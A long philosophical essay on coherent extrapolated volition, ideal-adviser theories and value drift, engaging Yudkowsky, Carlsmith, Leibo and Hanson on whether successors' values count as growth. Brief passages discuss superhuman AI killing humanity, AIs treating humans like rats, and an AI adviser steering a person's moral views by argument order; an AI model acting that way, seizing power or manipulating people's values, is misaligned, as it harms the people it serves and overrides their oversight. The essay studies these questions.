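Suppose the AI extrapolates very far and finds an 80% chance that our distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In general, he wants distance and spread to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that".

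A warning usually rules out one narrow part of the future, whereas a command rules out everything except one narrow part. So if the AI has mispredicted our distant selves, a false warning will normally do less damage than a false command. This reasoning is sensible, but some prohibitions are as drastic as any command. A ban on every change to the human body, for instance, would rule out an enormous range of futures. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by requiring more agreement for a veto that excludes a wider range of futures.

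Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky moved them out of the procedure. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never replace the programmers' first draft with something much better. He now treated the rules about coherence and influence as guesses about what people would choose for a "Nice Place to Live". The veto for distant selves is therefore his opinion about a good arrangement, and CEV might produce a different one. He kept the instruction that a young AI should never guess. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

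### Moral growth without a fixed destination

Yudkowsky complains that everyone he meets has "Four Great Moral Principles" to program into an AI, and that nobody asks what happens if the principles are wrong. People who make their present values permanent also preserve the mistakes they haven't noticed yet. Arbital gives the example that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, it would have spent eternity arranging glorious deaths in battle.

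CEV is meant to find such mistakes early. The AI extrapolates our moral growth to the point where we would realise that some ordinary practice is a crime, and it doesn't wait for us to get there ourselves. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." His candidates include things that hardly anyone objects to, such as buying mass-produced tools or leaving people ignorant of the basic laws of physics. He wants the AI to be able to tell us if these are crimes, though he isn't predicting that they will turn out to be.

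Later values aren't better merely because they are later, so we can't simply let values change and trust the result. Looking back over history can easily mislead us about this. In Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), a character called Subhan points out that if you measure progress by closeness to your own values, a random walk will look like progress too. Suppose a society changed its views on marriage by rolling dice every generation. Its historians would find their great-grandparents' views strange and their parents' views fairly reasonable, and would conclude that the society had been moving steadily towards the truth. Almost everyone accepts that the end of slavery was progress, but our approval of it doesn't by itself answer Subhan's objection.

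Predicting what people will think in a thousand years would not help either, because by then, according to Arbital, they may have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. The Greeks needed a description of how a change of mind can be an improvement, without a list of the conclusions it should reach. The entry suggests changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better.

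If people follow such changes far enough, they may end up somewhere that would appal them today. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He also thinks something about our own future is guaranteed to horrify us, however well things go.

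Yudkowsky still considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acts. The judge would have little to go by except their own horror at what they saw. Arbital illustrates the dilemma with Greeks who may reject a wonderful future because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but who could all be turned into paperclips by a programming error if they virtuously refuse to look.

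### A test for successors

Yudkowsky never turned CEV into a test for successors' values. The test below is a reconstruction based mainly on his remark about climbing from the foothills and on Arbital's account of how a change of mind can be an improvement.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, whether a successor's values result from growth or drift depends on the causes of the changes that led to them from the values people hold now. A change counts as growth if the people about to change, understanding its cause, would want an AI to include the effects of that cause when it worked out their wishes. The successor's values are the result of growth only if every change meets this condition. Otherwise, they have drifted.

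A single bad step is enough to turn growth into drift, because it corrupts the people who judge every later step. The man who took the pill would approve of further pills, but his approval doesn't count. A series of good steps is growth, however strange the final values look from the start.

The test also depends on what caused a change in values, not on the conclusion reached. The society that turned against slavery only because the price of sugar collapsed fails, even if reflection would have led it to the same view. If sugar becomes expensive again, nothing will stop that society from changing back.

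A slave owner might read the memoir of an escaped slave, learn what life on his own land is like, and see that he would call it monstrous if anyone did it to his children. He would then have learned facts, heard an argument and noticed an inconsistency in himself. If he already wanted to know the truth and to be just, he would want all of that to count. His grandson accepts black neighbours as equals after growing up among them, and perhaps a later descendant marries one. The slave owner might have hated the thought of that marriage, but each generation judges the next step, so he doesn't get to judge all the changes from his starting point.

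Abolition did not always happen like this. Some owners gave up their slaves because an army made them, and then taught their children to admire whoever had won. Those families did not grow by giving in, though they may have grown afterwards. Hanson doubts that arguments have done much to change anyone's values, and if he is right, less of the history of abolition will count as growth under this test than most of us would like. That would not show that abolition was a mistake, since the people of 1800 might still have come to support it if they had known more and thought longer.

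For ten years a watch company shows boys admired athletes wearing expensive watches. The boys grow up feeling that a man without such a watch is a failure. They have learned nothing about watches or failure, and the advertisements contained no argument. If someone had explained the campaign to them beforehand, few would have wanted its effects counted as part of what they "really" wanted. The change is drift, even though they now love their watches. But if an advertisement shows people what happens to a driver without a seat belt and they start to care about seat belts, the change counts as growth, because they have learned a fact.

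Coherent extrapolated volition would probably count some changes in our human descendants' values as growth and others as drift. Suppose they no longer care about privacy. In one history, they slowly made a world in which nobody could use a secret to hurt anyone, argued about what secrets were still for, and found that they were happier without them. In another, companies that sold personal records raised forty generations of children who had never been alone. Both histories might end with people who say exactly the same things about privacy. Only the first is growth, but the descendants would very likely be taught that version in school even if the second were true.

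The alien traders are harder to judge because their description leaves out their history. If engineers built them and gave them incomprehensible wants by accident, no chain of human reflection leads to those wants, so our values neither grew nor drifted into theirs. The test then gives us no reason to treat their wants as an improvement on ours, although living humans might still decide on reflection to welcome them. But suppose the traders began as human minds running on computers and became strange over ten thousand years, by steps that each earlier stage would have wanted counted. Then their wants are our long-distance volition, and by this test they have grown. Under Yudkowsky's rules for distant selves, that would be a good reason not to destroy whatever they treasure and a weak reason to start producing it now. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible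 volition, but only for "a comprehensible reason". A record of those ten thousand years of good steps might be such a reason if we could inspect it.

**The paperclip maximiser** is the easiest of the three cases, and it fails. Nobody learned or argued their way to wanting only paperclips. If somebody gradually changed a person into such a machine through steps that each looked harmless, one step would eventually remove her concern for her friends or her capacity to feel anything. For the change to pass, she would have to want that step to count as part of her own wishes. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably agree, even in the limit of extrapolation, that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. The distance is also short, since even Fred the hunter-gatherer can say no today.

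### Whether humanity has a hidden goal to find

Some critics of CEV doubt that there is anything for it to find. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to the idea that everybody shares some deep and perhaps hidden objective, such as minimising suffering, and that people disagree only because they misunderstand it. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as an example of the search for such an objective. They think societies work despite conflicts that no argument will remove, because people have ways of settling conflicts and living together anyway. They also suspect that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the others.

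Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) made the objection more precise in *Societal and technological progress*. They call the assumption that rational people will end up agreeing, given enough information, time and freedom from bias, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". People have taken fairness, one of the team's examples, to mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. The team argues that education and time to think don't seem to resolve such deep disagreements.

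A defender can reply that CEV doesn't rely on the axiom. Yudkowsky has said that "coherent" is an instruction to the AI to act only where people's volitions cohere and to keep options open elsewhere, not a claim that they will cohere. The 2004 paper allows for the answer that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to force agreement in that case. In Arbital's version, if people agree that they don't want to be eaten by paperclip maximisers but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents them from being eaten and leaves the pizza alone.

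This is a good answer to the charge that CEV needs a single hidden goal. Still, Yudkowsky clearly hopes for much agreement. He points out that the hatreds of hostile nations cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. Leibo and colleagues grant that careful versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, but they object that even these versions rank an imagined, improved wish above what people actually say they want. The example of Fred's boxes shows that this ranking is sometimes right, but not whether it is right for a question as different as fairness.

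The complaint also applies to the test for successors, because people disagree about what counts as learning. Leibo and colleagues note that some communities settle questions by experiment and others by sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. A girl from a village that trusts its elders might read a philosopher and stop obeying them. Her university teachers would say she had learned something, while her grandmother would say a stranger had corrupted her. If the girl's own earlier standards decide, and she trusted only the elders, her change of mind fails the test. The slave owner's would also fail if he had trusted only a preacher who defended slavery.

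The 2004 paper suggests a solution. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but who would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. This Fred is muddled, and the AI needn't treat his refusal as final. Perhaps the slave owner is muddled in the same way, if he refuses to read the memoir but would be ashamed to discover that everything in it was true. However, somebody can check where the diamond is by opening the box, and it is much less clear what the girl and her grandmother could check.

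## Where the test of reflective endorsement gives no single answer

By the time Yudkowsky proposed CEV, philosophers had spent half a century developing ideal-adviser theories, which try to describe the right judge for disputes like the one between the girl and her grandmother. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every relevant fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience and has no favourites. Firth's observer is the same for everybody, but most later writers preferred an improved version of the person whose good is in question. Richard Brandt asked which of your desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, and David Lewis asked what you would want to want if you could fully imagine having it.

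Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual, uninformed self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. Michael Smith used a similar test for what people have reason to do, and expected all fully rational advisers to end up agreeing.

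In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) grants that it is appealing to think a person's good depends on something in her. If it didn't, she could reasonably ask why she should care about it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that philosophers usually use the ideal adviser to explain what the good is, while CEV only has to give Yudkowsky's AI a workable way of estimating it. But anyone who judges successors by reflective endorsement alone, with no moral truth behind it, is using endorsement to explain what the good is, as the philosophers do. *Against Utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, quotes the philosopher David Enoch as saying that typical idealisers think the adviser's responses determine what we have reason to do, rather than track independent facts about it. On that view, two equally good advisers can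 disagree without either being wrong.

### Why the adviser may be no help

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because of the difficulty of comparing lives. To choose between being a monk and being a soldier, your adviser apparently needs to know what each life is like from the inside. If she lives as a monk first, that will colour her years as a soldier, but if she forgets the monastery before joining the army, she can no longer compare the two. Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's points, that the limits we remove from the adviser help explain how we can value things at all. For example, a fisherman who has known only one harbour may love it in a way that someone who had lived in every harbour could not.

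In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that an adviser like this could exist. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains her point with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating each life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is vexing to imagine, not that she is impossible. That seems fair, but an adviser nobody can imagine clearly is not much use as a standard of value for judging successors.

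Rosati also asks why we should care what the adviser wants. Suppose a woman likes to tell her friends their faults and has no empathy for them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and so may want her to stop. The woman may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary version of himself who loves it wants him to order the pie. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends the adviser by counting a person's ideals among her motives, but this helps only if the woman already wishes she were kinder.

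The gap gets much wider if the adviser knows everything. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines, in patterns that compute something he can't explain. He says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. To Carlsmith, galaxy Joe is hard to tell from one of the alien traders.

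### Two orders, two answers

Suppose the changed humans no longer grieve for their dead. Marta, who is alive today, is unsure whether this would be a loss. She will hear two arguments on the question.

Argument A is that grief hurts the living and does nothing for the dead. Evolution gave us both grief and the feeling that it is precious, so we shouldn't trust that feeling.

Argument B is a story about a man whose daughter dies in the afternoon. He takes a pill, and by evening he is dancing at a party. Marta is appalled and concludes that being ready to suffer for people is part of loving them.

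If she hears A first, she learns to distrust her feelings about grief. The story still upsets her, but she thinks she already knows why, so she doesn't let it change her mind much. If she hears B first, she comes to believe that grief belongs to love. A then seems to her to have an obvious counterexample, because it implies that the man at the party did nothing wrong.

Suppose we score Marta's view on a rough scale, where she starts at 0 and positive numbers mean she thinks losing grief would be fine. An argument moves her 1 point if it opposes a view she already holds and 4 points otherwise. If she hears A and then B, she moves to +4 and then back to +3, but if she hears B first, she moves to −4 and then back to −3. In either case she stays there, because she would learn nothing new from hearing either argument again. Each Marta approves of how she reached her view and can explain where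 the other went wrong.

It isn't obvious that a rational Marta would give both arguments equal weight, which would leave her at 0, with no opinion, in either order. What we have already accepted ought to affect how we treat the next argument, or we would never learn anything from the first.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that if a hunter-gatherer named Fred spent years learning to write an AI, different possible versions of him would probably write different AIs. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would record this disagreement as "spread" and leave the options open. Later, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he wrote that the best way to handle many versions of one person was probably Nick Bostrom's "parliament", in which every version gets a voice. He added that the only limit on the number of voices was how many the hardware could model.

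A parliament of Martas is a sensible way to make a decision when one is needed, but its vote depends on how many of them heard A first, which depends on how somebody set up the simulation. If half of them did, they tie on whether grief can go, and if two thirds did, they will probably vote that it can.

### The first draft matters

CEV faces a more general version of this problem, since its first draft may affect which final definition of people's volition it reaches. Yudkowsky calls the possible final definitions "attractors". Each would be the best by its own standard, so once CEV reached one, it would stay there.

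Yudkowsky's remarks about infants show how large the difference could be. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, since the push toward adulthood comes from its genes and its parents. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that extrapolated each individual separately, following only what was in the baby's mind, might turn it into a sort of super-infant. If the AI starts from what humanity as a whole would want, it can take the parents' wishes into account, and the baby will probably grow up. Yudkowsky prefers the collective draft, partly because it could later switch to the individual one but not the other way round. He adds that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way, a view the super-infants would presumably share.

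If there turn out to be several such endpoints, Yudkowsky's response is "okay. Whatever", so long as we end up in a nice place to live. He says small accidents shape the future anyway, and a bird chirping in the programmers' window might change the result. An engineer who needs one good outcome and doesn't mind which can reasonably take this attitude, but someone who wants to know whether a successor's values are good can't. And to check that a place is nice, Yudkowsky has to use an idea of niceness he already has, so he is no longer relying on the procedure alone.

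More reflection may not remove the problem. Carlsmith tried defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought. He then wondered why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the work of the first ones. He couldn't find a natural place to stop. He allows that all the procedures might agree if they ran long enough, but nobody has shown that they would.

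More time would not settle how to reflect, either. Philosophers often describe good moral thinking as a balance between general principles and judgments about particular cases. They rarely say how much weight each should get, and Marta's two histories weight them differently. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that we might use whatever balance works in subjects that have right answers, such as physics. But scientists favour simple theories because simple theories have often turned out to be true. If there is no independent truth about value, it is unclear why simplicity should count in favour of a moral theory.

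### Who decides what counts as reflection?

The obvious solution is to let people choose their own way of reflecting. Yudkowsky suggests roughly this when he has the AI consider people as if they were "more the people we wished we were".

People can be wrong about how to reflect. Someone may be happy to stare at a whirling pattern of pixels that will make him believe whatever its designer chose. Another person may want to fix her opinions now and never hear another argument. Saying that they wouldn't choose these methods if they had thought about it more assumes a better kind of thinking, which we would still have to specify.

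We could instead count a method as good only if people would approve of it after using it, but that requirement is far too easy to satisfy. The man who took the pill approves of having taken it. If I could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips, I could probably also make you remember it as a moment of insight.

In a less extreme case from Carlsmith, imagine a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. You know it would change you too. Should your adviser read it? You now think the book is a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it you would think you had learned something. If you refuse to let the adviser read it, you are using your current values to settle the matter in advance, but insisting that the adviser read it also depends on a value, that of hearing everything.

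Yudkowsky sides with present values, at least in extreme cases. In the same comment thread, he considers a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks it is wonderful. He doesn't want an AI to treat the addict's enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin. He wants to judge what the addict would feel by his current values, rather than simply adopt the addict's desires. This is surely right about heroin, but it is much less clear for a life of prayer, or for parenthood, which people also say you can't understand until it has changed you.

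*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses the suspicion that people who ground value in our attitudes have no good reason to idealise those attitudes. Correcting plain mistakes seems innocent. Sobel's example is a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, who doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage, and better information would help her get one. But nothing Marta learns about grief would help her get what she wants in this way, because she is deciding what to want.

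Some circularity is unavoidable, and it isn't always bad. We use our memories to check our memories, but if I remember that the shop is on the left and walk into a wall, I find out that something is wrong. Yudkowsky himself says that reality "hits back" against false beliefs but not in the same way against a choice of goals. A person who reflects badly about value may therefore never discover the mistake.

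### Other people as paperclip maximisers

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith turns from disagreement between possible versions of one person to disagreement between different people. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so a future built on a slightly wrong version of them could be worth almost nothing. For instance, successors who never got bored might spend eternity replaying one excellent experience. Carlsmith points out that several of his friends would be content with that, or with happy lives inside experience machines. If they would still think so after reflection, they are more or less paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

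How much a difference in values matters can depend on how hard someone optimises. Ann scores a future by multiplying people's happiness by their contact with reality, which runs from 0 to 1. Ben cares only about happiness. In ordinary life nearly everyone's contact with reality is about 1, so Ann and Ben agree about hospitals, schools and holidays, and might never notice that their values differ. But if Ben could rearrange the galaxies, and discovered that experience machines produce the most happiness, he would choose a future with perhaps 1,000 units of happiness and no contact with reality. Ann would score that future at 1,000 × 0, or zero.

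Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Carlsmith also imagines utilitarians who agree that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, then split over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure. And many people mostly want good things for themselves and their families, so Bob's and Sally's ideal futures may differ simply because they focus on different people.

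Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that a person can't trust even their future self. Reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion could slightly but permanently change their values, so only their present self could safely run the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he asks what stops the argument from reaching that conclusion. The usual answer is that humans would converge on reflection, which he calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended" hypothesis. Two years later, readers were still discussing how to reply.

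I would add, to speak with the numbers, nothing about convergence is needed if fragility itself is less general than it looks.

Ben's future is worth nothing to Ann because she multiplies happiness by contact with reality. If she instead added 200 points for full contact with reality, his future would be worth 1,000 to her, against 1,100 for a real world with 900 units of happiness. That would be a disappointment but not a catastrophe. The loss can also be one-sided. Under her original multiplying rule, Ann would choose that real world, which Ben would value at 900 out of a possible 1,000. So a small difference in values can be disastrous or trivial, depending on what the difference is. Carlsmith mentions a similar complaint by Katja Grace, who noted that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular kinds of "slightly different".

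### Why nobody fears population growth

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought the argument proved too much. If other people's values really differ from ours, and adding powerful agents with different values makes our position worse, then ordinary population growth should alarm us, because each new person reduces our share of the world's power. Yet the commenter doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He also wasn't worried by an Earth with 80 billion agents of roughly human ability, 90% of them AIs, provided they weren't warlike, fitted into our culture and didn't band together against us.

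Another reader objected that people's values overlap a great deal in ordinary life. Practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care at least a little about strangers. Population growth would be frightening if all the new people were ruthless liars who would rob anyone they safely could. The commenter answered that even selfish people have reason to trade and obey the law, because they will have to deal with the same neighbours tomorrow.

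Different values aren't enough to make someone a threat. A baby born today may grow up to hold views that would appal us, but she will be one person among billions, with no way to impose them on the galaxies. Carlsmith draws a related lesson, that much of what looks like a problem about values is really about the balance of power. His argument was about an agent that can optimise everything without any check, which a baby can't do.

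The commenter's reply is also about self-interest. He says he cares mostly about his own life, which a larger and richer population may well improve. Someone asking whether the far future will be good can grant this and still worry about who ends up with that future. The changed humans replace us and eventually hold all the power, rather than joining us as extra neighbours. People accept that their grandchildren will replace them, but they usually expect to recognise their grandchildren's values, and few have thought about the next thousand years.

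### Reflection with an AI to help

An AI adviser could make some of these problems easier. It could find arguments Marta would never have come across and correct her mistakes about what grief does to people. It could also predict how she would respond to A and B in each order, and tell her before she heard either. She would then know that her eventual opinion depended on the order, and might hold it less confidently.

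However, the adviser must still present one argument first. If it knows that starting with A will make her indifferent to grief, it must either, in effect, choose her opinion or leave the choice to chance. Millions of people using the same adviser might all hear A first, and their resulting agreement would look like convergence.

Carl Shulman suggested to Carlsmith that one way to spot illegitimate persuasion is to ask whether the method would have worked whatever its message. An adviser that could talk Marta into either view of grief, or into worshipping bricks, would fail this test. The test is a useful warning sign, but it also flags influences that few people want to disown, such as the process that attaches us to our home towns and would have attached us to other towns just as well. It can also miss ideas that may take over a mind because of what they say, as the egoist novel does. An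 honest adviser could warn Marta about such a book, but whether she ought to read it depends on the same judgment about good reflection that she wanted help with.

### What the test can still rule out

Some answers are still better than others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. These selves may disagree about incomprehensible things but still agree that torturing cats is a mistake.

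This suggests a more cautious way to use the test. We could try every procedure that seems reasonable, with the arguments in many different orders, and accept or reject a successor's values only when all the results agree. If the results differ, the test gives no verdict. Which procedures seem reasonable still depends on our present values, so the test is still circular, but the circularity does less harm because adding or removing a doubtful procedure will often leave the verdict unchanged.

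The paperclip maximiser fails the test under practically every procedure for reflection. Somebody could design a procedure that it would pass, but that procedure would have to resemble brainwashing, and we would need a reason to include it. Marta can be undecided about grief and still know that she doesn't want a universe of paperclips with nobody in it.

The test gives a mixed result for the changed humans. If they have come to enjoy cruelty for its own sake, most people would probably condemn that part of their values on reflection, whatever order the reflection took. If they have stopped grieving, one Marta thinks they have lost something precious and the other thinks they have recovered from an illness. More facts about their lives might help, but by hypothesis both Martas could know all of those facts and still disagree.

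Our idealised selves may agree even less about the alien traders. Some might come to love what the traders want, as galaxy Joe loves his patterns of light, and others might find nothing in it. Nearly all would count honesty in the traders' favour, but that wouldn't settle whether the things the traders make are worth having.

When reflective endorsement gives no single answer, Carlsmith thinks that we have to choose, and that no version of ourselves can do it for us. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow him. Even if you knew what you would become under certain conditions, you would still have to decide what to do about it.

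## Hanson on how selection and culture change values

Robin Hanson thinks that our values came from genes and culture, that selection kept the ones that spread, and that reflection had little to do with it. He expects the same process to keep changing values enormously, whether or not anyone builds AI.

### Farmers at work, foragers at home

Hanson writes in "Which Of Your Origins Are You?" (2023) that most people absorb the values of their local culture and mix them with a personality that comes from their genes. Culture changes much faster than genes. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson explains to the AI researcher Katja Grace that societies try out different practices, and that a practice spreads when its followers survive, multiply or attract imitators.

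His main example is the move from foraging to farming. Farmers came to hold values that suited farm life, such as obedience to authority, without anyone having to decide that obedience was right. As people have grown rich over the last few centuries, the pressure behind those values has eased, and we have partly gone back to forager values. We still act like farmers at work, where we put up with bosses and hierarchies, but outside work we live more like foragers, in that we travel, make art and are more promiscuous.

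Hanson listed the causes of such changes in his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *On Value Drift*. Competition spreads the values of whoever wins. Power also passes from one group to another by luck, individuals change their minds in complicated ways, and whole cultures change together. Inertia works against these changes, because values tied to entrenched institutions are hard to shift. Hanson thinks the overall result looks like a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction, and he sees no obvious limit to how far values can drift.

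One reader asked on Overcoming Bias how many dimensions the random walk of values has. If values could move only left or right, they would keep returning to where they started. But attitudes to gods, family, work and death can all change separately, and a random walk in that many dimensions rarely returns to its starting point.

Hanson doubts that human nature tightly limits how far values can drift. He thinks the main lesson of anthropology is that human values vary a great deal, and he expects genetic engineering to make them vary more. Ems, or emulated human brains, would inherit our flexibility, and engineers could make them more flexible by editing them directly. So even a world that kept AI from ever taking control could end up with values very far from ours.

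### The argument against Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that a superhuman AI would kill us all. Hanson spent publication day reading it and replied the same day with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias. He paraphrases their case roughly like this:

1. Knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances.
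2. So nobody can predict what the descendants of today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful than we are.
3. Most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us.
4. Joyful minds, or minds with anything else of value in them, are rare among possible minds, so the AIs will probably have little value themselves.

The first step is the important one, and there are good examples of it. Someone who knew only how humans evolved would hardly have guessed that we would like sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value, or have sex with contraception.

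Hanson points out that the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to computers. Selection will shape our human descendants too, they will live in new circumstances, and they will be far more powerful than anyone who still has our values. By the same reasoning, they should turn out joyless and kill everyone weaker than themselves. Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much, because it implies that "they" will kill "us" however we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them".

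An argument proves too much if its premises also imply something we know to be false. This objection works only if the premises are equally plausible in both cases, and it isn't clear that they are. We can predict quite a lot about a person born in a thousand years if she has a human brain. She will get hungry, she will probably become attached to whoever brings her up, and she will be bored if nothing happens. The symmetry therefore depends on humans being about as changeable as AIs.

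Hanson accepts that this is the crux. He says he sees much less difference in pliability than other people do, because culture makes humans quite pliable. But he conceded in 2018 that AIs other than ems could in principle have any values. He expected them to be fairly human in practice, at least at first, because they would take over jobs and social roles that humans used to fill. The symmetry therefore depends on this forecast.

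Readers of the 2018 post had already pressed him on this. One said that an evolved nature constrains human values, while a company can change an AI's values with its next software update. In what appears to be his reply, Hanson questions how different humans and AIs are in this respect and adds that he never called value drift unimportant. Another reader used Hanson's own mechanism to argue that, because AIs reproduce quite differently from us, competition may favour quite different values in them, and they might find it best to treat us the way we treat wolves or rats.

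Hanson also doubts the book's premises. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that training gives some evidence of what an AI will want later, and that people may have a long time to reward the behaviour they like. If he is right about these points, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about AI even if human values never change again.

### Forty generations

Some of the people Hanson talked to accepted the symmetry but said AI was worse because it would change faster. He replied that human culture also changes fairly fast, and that he didn't see why he should care about clock time. He suggested that what matters is how much change there is relative to the events the creatures live through.

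If each generation kept 95% of the previous generation's values, and lost values never came back, about 13% of the original values would remain after forty generations. That would take humans a thousand years, at 25 years per generation. Minds that lived a thousand times faster would take one year. These figures are all invented, and nobody has measured such rates.

Hanson thinks a given change in values is equally bad, or equally harmless, whether it takes fast minds a year or humans a millennium. People usually give later losses less weight. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year gives a loss next year 99% of its full weight, and the same loss in a thousand years less than a hundredth of 1%. They would fear the fast minds and be indifferent to the changed humans. Hanson thinks an altruist's discount rate should follow the actual rate of change, not calendar time, which would give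 the two losses equal weight.

This seems right about how strange the final values are, since the figure is 13% however long the change takes. But the speed matters to people who share the world with the fast minds. A woman who is forty today will die long before the changed humans arrive, but she will be only forty-one when the fast minds have gone through the same forty generations, and she will have to live with the result.

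Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, makes a similar point in another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. He thinks people would accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but not an abrupt takeover, partly because they would have much less opportunity to influence whatever was replacing them. At a loss of 1% per generation, values would take about two hundred generations, or five thousand years, to fall to 13%, so people would have a long time to object.

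Hanson's measure counts the events that "key creatures" experience, so the result depends on which creatures are key. When Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that change won't outrun our ability to adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answered that "we" are whoever dominates the economy. If the fast minds dominate it, change may outrun the forty-one-year-old's ability to adapt even though the fast minds adapt perfectly well.

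Applying the 95% figure to every value also implies that all values are equally easy to lose. A commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguishes ultimate values, such as warmth, food and freedom from pain, from proximate ones, such as whether to worship the moon god or the sun god. The ultimate values are mostly in our biology, and people can often rediscover the proximate ones from their surroundings. If biology fixed a tenth of our values and the rest decayed as before, about 22% would remain after forty generations, and the total would never fall below 10%. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have something like this in mind, and that they dismiss cultural change because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. But if he is right about genetic engineering and ems, people could choose to change even the tenth that biology had fixed.

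### More worry or less

A commenter on Hanson's 2025 post compares valuable things to a car engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to the blueprint will certainly ruin one, but a competent engineer who wants the engine to run can change the design without breaking it. In the same way, the commenter argues, fun will survive into the future if beings who love fun deliberately make other beings who love it.

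This answers the title of Hanson's post well, since it explains why value could be fragile without every change being fatal. It does less to distinguish AIs from human descendants. On Hanson's account, nobody designed the changes in human values for most of history, yet the resulting values still seem good to us. Perhaps human brains keep repairing the damage, or perhaps our ancestors would think our values are ruined.

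Hanson holds that the ancient Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection. If he is right, that supports Carlsmith's call for more control rather than a case for less worry. Hanson also seems to think that we should follow the Greeks' example in how tightly we control our descendants' values. Carlsmith finds these views awkward together because they would lead to a future that horrifies us on reflection, and he asks why that would be good.

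In 2018 Hanson mostly argued that we can't prevent value drift. He wrote that the situation may seem "pretty dire" to anyone who wants the distant future to have values close to theirs. He could understand wanting a world government to stop the drift, though he thought that too hard and too dangerous for now. He called value drift "possibly lamentable" and ended with the prayer for serenity to accept what we cannot change. His reasons for not trying to stop the drift don't show that it is harmless, and most of them would no longer apply if someone found a safe way to stop it.

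In the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a critic caricatures Hanson as saying that, because future humans may not keep our values either, we should be fairly relaxed about robots murdering us within the decade. This leaves out that Hanson expects the AIs to start out somewhat like us and to keep much of that likeness. But the critic's version does point to a real difference between the cases, since being murdered is bad for the victim whatever the killer values, and customs can change over a thousand years without killing anyone.

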